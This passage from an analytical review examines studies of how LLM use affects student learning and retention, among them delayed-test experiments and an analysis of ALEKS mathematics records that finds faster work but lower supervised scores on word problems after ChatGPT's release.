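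Many classroom studies measure "learning performance" by marking work that students did with the AI, a more basic problem that correct data would not have solved. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students prepared one medical case with a custom chatbot and another without it. Teachers marked the work done with the chatbot about 0.7 standard deviations higher, but on a later two-question quiz the difference was 0.2 points and just missed statistical significance. A meta-analysis that uses the 0.7 figure is therefore measuring the quality of the prepared work. If it uses the practice scores from Bastani and colleagues' trial, it records a large benefit from a tool that lowered exam results.

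*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a more recent meta-analysis, reports that effects did not vary significantly with the measurement tool, discipline, course length or model version. How researchers measure learning may still matter, because detecting a difference between subgroups takes many studies, and students can do either a quiz or an essay with or without AI. The first thing to check in a meta-analysis on this subject is how many of its studies took the AI away before the test.

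### What a fifteen-minute effect implies

Liu and colleagues warn that if such effects persist and accumulate, months or years of daily AI use could have profound consequences that are hard to reverse. They acknowledge that their trials can't test this, because each person took the test immediately after losing the AI.

The adults in the fractions trials had learned fractions at school, most of them many years earlier, and ten minutes with GPT-5 can't have erased that. The people without AI had just warmed up on a dozen problems, while those who had copied answers had not. A gap like this between the groups might well disappear by the next morning, or after three or four problems without help.

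The effects also cannot add up in full from session to session. If each session permanently lowered a person's score by 0.2 standard deviations, 20 sessions would lower it by 4, putting that person below practically everyone in the control group. Some of the loss must fade between sessions, or later sessions must do less harm than the first.

Missed practice can accumulate, however. A pupil who has an LLM do eleven problems a night, five nights a week, misses about 2,000 problems in a 36-week school year. Unlike the adults in the trials, she may never have learned the skill. The most worrying inference from the trials is therefore about people learning something for the first time, and it depends on whether they keep having an LLM do their practice. There is some sign that they do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found weaker results on supervised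 maths questions in the years after ChatGPT's release.

A better trial would test people again the next day, pay them for correct answers, and include a group with a printed answer key. It would also need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The second fractions trial had groups of 308 and 277, which gave it about a two-in-three chance.

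## Measuring what learners retain weeks, months and years later

Most researchers who test people without AI after they have used it do so within an hour, so some of the performance gap they find may be temporary. For a student whose exam is weeks or months away, retention (what she still knows or can do without help after a delay) matters more.

Delaying a test can also change which way of studying looks better. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either reread a passage or try to recall it. The students who reread did slightly better on a test five minutes later, but those who practised recalling it did clearly better after a week. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a paper on the design of AI tutors, concludes that reading an AI's solution is not enough and that a tutor should make students retrieve the idea again later.

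Using an LLM could lower students' scores on a delayed test because they learn less or because they forget faster. Suppose students who practise alone score 70% at the end of the session and 50% a month later. If students who practise with an LLM score 60% and then 40%, they learned less but forgot at the same rate. If they score 70% and then 40%, they learned as much but forgot faster. The scores after a month are 50% and 40% in both cases, so researchers need an early test as well. Since taking a test is also practice in recalling, they should ideally test different people at each time.

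### Experiments with a delayed test

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI, randomly assigning them to work either with ChatGPT or without any AI tool. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4 on the ordinary website, with no guidance beyond a reminder to verify claims and not to copy. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited everyone to a session without revealing its purpose and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 ChatGPT users who came answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the 42 students who came from the other group (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

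Making the test a surprise strengthened the design, because nobody could revise for it. But 35 of the 120 students never took the test, and Barcaui did not monitor whether the group without AI avoided using it. Each student also prepared only one topic, while the test covered all of them, so many questions were probably about topics a student had at most heard classmates present.

The ChatGPT users may have remembered less because they studied for about half as long, a reported 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the others. Barcaui adjusted for study time and still found a gap of 0.65 points on a ten-point scale (interval 0.19 to 1.11), down from 1.1, and concludes that ChatGPT does harm that shorter study time doesn't explain. The published figures don't support this conclusion. The groups' study times overlapped so little that few students were comparable, which should have made the adjusted estimate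 much less certain than the raw one, but its interval is narrower. From the published standard deviations, the interval should run from about −0.4 to +1.7, which includes no effect.

Whether to adjust for study time is also debatable. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, deliberately did not adjust for it because the tool itself changes how long people work. If a student finishes in half the time and stops studying, the lost study time is part of the LLM's effect on her learning.

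Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. But Barcaui did not test the students at the end of the two weeks, and the forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users could equally well have known less at that point.

Bergh and Vassar gave 55 Australian computing students 30 minutes to write three short programs in C, using either ChatGPT or a Google search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the Google group 69%. Both groups then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and answered the same ten again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT group scored 41% the first time and 39% the second, while the Google group scored 53% and 52%. The gap was already present at the end of the session and hardly changed. This suggests that the ChatGPT group did not forget faster, but the evidence is weak because two days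 is short and answering the questions once may have helped both groups remember.

Some of the ten questions were about the students' own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who worked without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 48% of those who used it. The people who wrote essays with ChatGPT also had trouble quoting their own work, but programmers seldom need to recite code. The total score combines this kind of recall with understanding of C. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI help improved coding but made no significant difference to retention immediately or a week later.

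Learners also use LLMs to understand a text when they have no work to hand over. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested this with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools, and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, on apartheid and the Cuban missile crisis. They studied one with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. For the other, about half took notes without the chatbot and the rest took notes with it. Three days later, they took a test they had not been told about.

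Pupils who studied one passage with the chatbot and took notes on another averaged 8.8 out of 20 on factual questions about the first and 10.8 about the second (d = 0.44). On questions about what the passages only implied, they averaged 4.0 and 4.9 out of 12 (d = 0.38). Adding notes to the chatbot helped only a little compared with the chatbot alone (d = 0.13 and 0.14). Each pupil tried two methods, so differences in ability between pupils can't explain these gaps.

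The experiment had no condition in which pupils only read a passage, so it can't show whether the chatbot harmed memory, had no effect, or helped less than notes did. Kreijkes and colleagues left out this condition partly because they had too few pupils and partly because they assumed that almost any activity beats passive reading. The pupils were also more used to taking notes than to using an LLM. About half often or always took notes when reading for school, while about 15% used an LLM that often.

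Yet of the pupils who tried both methods, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text. They gave these ratings right after studying, when easy reading feels like learning. Students who tell pollsters that AI helps them learn are presumably relying on the same feeling.

### When AI makes learners recall

An LLM can also be used to quiz learners. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), about 60 students on two data science courses scored 89% after a week in which they answered multiple-choice questions written by an LLM, and 73% after a week without such questions. The two weeks presumably covered different material, so some of the difference may come from one week's material being harder. Teachers also had to check and correct the questions before using them.

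Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, tested Learn Your Way, a Google research tool that turns a textbook chapter into slides, audio lessons and text with built-in quizzes. Sixty American students aged 15 to 18 studied a chapter on the adolescent brain, either with the tool or as a PDF. Those who used the tool scored higher on a test immediately afterwards and on a short follow-up test at least three days later. Most of the researchers work for Google. Unlike the PDF, the tool quizzed students and showed them what to review, so a printed workbook might have produced some of the same gain.

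The evidence for chatbots that ask guiding questions is less clear. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students did no better on a quiz a few days after preparing a case with such a chatbot (1.8 out of 2) than after preparing without it (1.9). The small advantage for chatbot preparation on the later exam was not significant either, and students had presumably revised for that exam. Two questions per case are too few to measure retention.

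| Experiment | Comparison | Delay | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | ChatGPT or study without AI | 45 days | 0.68 standard deviations lower |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Chatbot or own notes | 3 days | 0.44 lower on facts, 0.38 lower on comprehension |
| Bergh and Vassar | ChatGPT or web search | 48 hours | 0.77 lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI or the web without AI | 1 week | Higher |
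| Heldreth and colleagues | Interactive AI textbook or PDF | At least 3 days | Higher |

The results differ partly because of what the learners did. Those who gained had answered quiz questions or, in Contractor and Reyes's trial at Middlebury College, had spent the time AI saved them on more reading. The delay before testing doesn't explain the difference, since both gains and losses appear within a week. None of these experiments tested learners after more than 45 days.

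### Ten years of records from a mathematics platform

Learning software records provide evidence over years, and they don't depend on students being honest about their AI use. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems with graph problems in records from ALEKS, a program that chooses mathematics problems to match what each student seems to know. More than four million students use it every year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires her to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so there is no text to paste. Chatbot use should therefore have sped up work on word problems more than on graph problems, whereas a general increase in students' speed or a change in the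 software should have affected both alike.

The records cover 3.2 million attempts between 2015 and 2025, from Grade 5 (about age 10) to college algebra. The model is

average log time = topic level + quarter level + β × word problem × quarters since ChatGPT

The topic level accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. The quarter level accounts for anything that affected every problem in a given quarter, such as the pandemic or a redesign. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and "quarters since ChatGPT" is 0 until late 2022 and then rises by one each quarter. β is therefore the change in time on word problems per quarter beyond any change in time on graph problems.

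Among college students β was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% a quarter. After eleven quarters, their time was 26.9% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73). High-school students' time fell by 31.3% and middle-school pupils' by 9.0%, with no detectable change in Grade 5. One would expect this age pattern if older students have freer access to chatbots and do more of their work unsupervised.

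The average fall of a quarter may be spread unevenly across students. The college figure is a drop of 0.31 in the average logarithm of time, which would result if students pasted about 14% of word problems into a chatbot and spent a tenth of the usual time on each (0.31 / ln 10). It would also result if they used AI on 45% of the problems and halved their time on those (0.31 / ln 2). The records can't show which is closer to what happened.

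The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, the times students spent on word problems and graph problems would have changed in parallel. Before ChatGPT, the trends were not quite parallel: time on word problems was rising relative to graph problems by 0.7% a quarter for college students and 0.5% for high-school students. Adjusting for this earlier rise makes the estimated fall after ChatGPT larger, at 35.8% for college students and 37.0% for high-school students. Rismanchian and colleagues nonetheless treat the learning times as supporting evidence and base their main claims on supervised tests.

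Those tests come from the ALEKS placement assessment, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The most convincing ALEKS result comes from 12.2 million response times, in which students working at home sped up on word problems by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision there was no change (interval −3.0% to +3.1%). Students had therefore not become quicker at word problems by themselves, and the difference is hard to explain except by outside help.

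### Whether students know less

Students could work faster and still know just as much, so Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether they answered the placement questions correctly. The software chooses most questions based on earlier answers, so stronger students get harder ones and a simple comparison would mislead. But it assigns one question in every 30 regardless of how the student is doing. Students gave 6,698 answers to such questions in supervised sessions between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

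Because an answer is either right or wrong, the same model now predicts the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%).

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller percentage fall in the number of correct answers. If students used to get 60% right, the odds were 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A 25% fall lowers the odds to 1.125, which means 1.125/2.125 ≈ 53% right. At the ends of the interval, students would get 46% or just over 59% right, so the true loss could be anywhere from less than 1 to 14 percentage points.

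The estimate corresponds to about 0.16 standard deviations by the usual conversion (0.29 × √3/π), close to the losses of 0.19 in the Turkish maths classes and 0.20 in the second fractions trial. The agreement is encouraging, but the interval is wide enough to include many other values.

Rismanchian and colleagues tested the apparent loss of knowledge by randomly shuffling the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the 66 questions 1,000 times and running the model each time. A change as large as the real one appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, and in 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty. The loss of knowledge is therefore a borderline finding, but no shuffle produced a change in working time as large as the real one.

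Rismanchian and colleagues also ran the model on 3,223 answers from students working without supervision. Among these answers, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85%, which would raise a 60% success rate to about 74%. They argue that only AI use could produce both a fall under supervision and a rise without it.

The two changes could have different causes, which weakens that argument. Chatbot use at home would explain the rise in unsupervised scores whether or not students' knowledge had changed. The fall in supervised scores could come from something else that lowered scores on word problems more than on graph problems. Students who entered college in 2025 were about 12 when schools closed in 2020, while those who entered in 2021 had by then learned most of their school mathematics. If the younger students lost more practice in reading or in setting up equations, their scores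 on word problems would have fallen even without ChatGPT.

Earlier data might have settled this, but the supervised answers cover only about nine quarters before ChatGPT, with roughly 300 answers in each. Rismanchian and colleagues found no trend in that period, but they could easily have missed one with so few answers. They also found no effect in "placebo" tests, which they ran as if the change had begun in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021. The supervised data begin after the first two of those dates, so those two tests can't add independent evidence.

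### What connects the faster work to the lower scores

The time records and the test answers come from different students, so no student was followed from pasted homework to placement test, and nobody directly observed AI use. The two findings should still be consistent in size. The share of correct answers fell from 60% to 53%, a drop of 7 points across all students. If students had pasted only 14% of word problems, their success on those problems would have to fall by about 50 points to produce that drop, which is not believable. If they had used AI on 45% of the problems, a believable fall of about 16 points would be enough. So either AI use was widespread but partial, or the true loss lies near the small end of its interval. Students also use chatbots for mathematics outside ALEKS, which would help explain the size of the drop.

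AI could have lowered the scores by letting students skip practice, and the software may have added to the loss. New students usually take a first placement test at home, practise the topics it identifies, and then take it again. If a student pastes the word problems into a chatbot the first time, the software records that she can solve them and may not give her the practice she needs. Researchers can't use the placement data to separate this effect from the loss caused by pasting the practice problems.

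Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has an interest in showing that its supervised tests and graph problems still measure real ability. But the findings also imply that students use a chatbot for much of the practice it sells, which does not help the company promote its product. The data are available only on request, and an independent team should repeat the analysis.

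The comparison may not work for much longer, because it depends on chatbots being unable to handle graph problems. Current models can read a screenshot, and agents can operate the controls on a web page. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is shifting. Once students use AI for both kinds of problem, the difference between the two will shrink. A 2027 update of the study could then seem to show that students had gone back to doing their own work, when they were giving more of it to AI.

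These records also measure school mathematics, not critical thinking. Solving a word problem takes some reasoning, since the student has to decide which facts matter and turn them into an equation, but she doesn't have to judge a source or weigh an argument. The lower scores are therefore relevant to critical thinking mainly because critical thinking depends on subject knowledge.

### What a long trial would need

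ALEKS compares successive groups of students, so it can't show what any one person forgets. A trial could measure forgetting by randomly assigning people to practise with or without an LLM, then testing half of each group straight away and the other half several months later. Detecting a 0.2 standard deviation increase in the gap between the two groups' scores would take about 780 people in each half-group, or roughly 3,100 in all, because the gap at each time is uncertain. If 29% of those due for the later test failed to appear, as in Barcaui's experiment, the team would need to recruit about 3,800.
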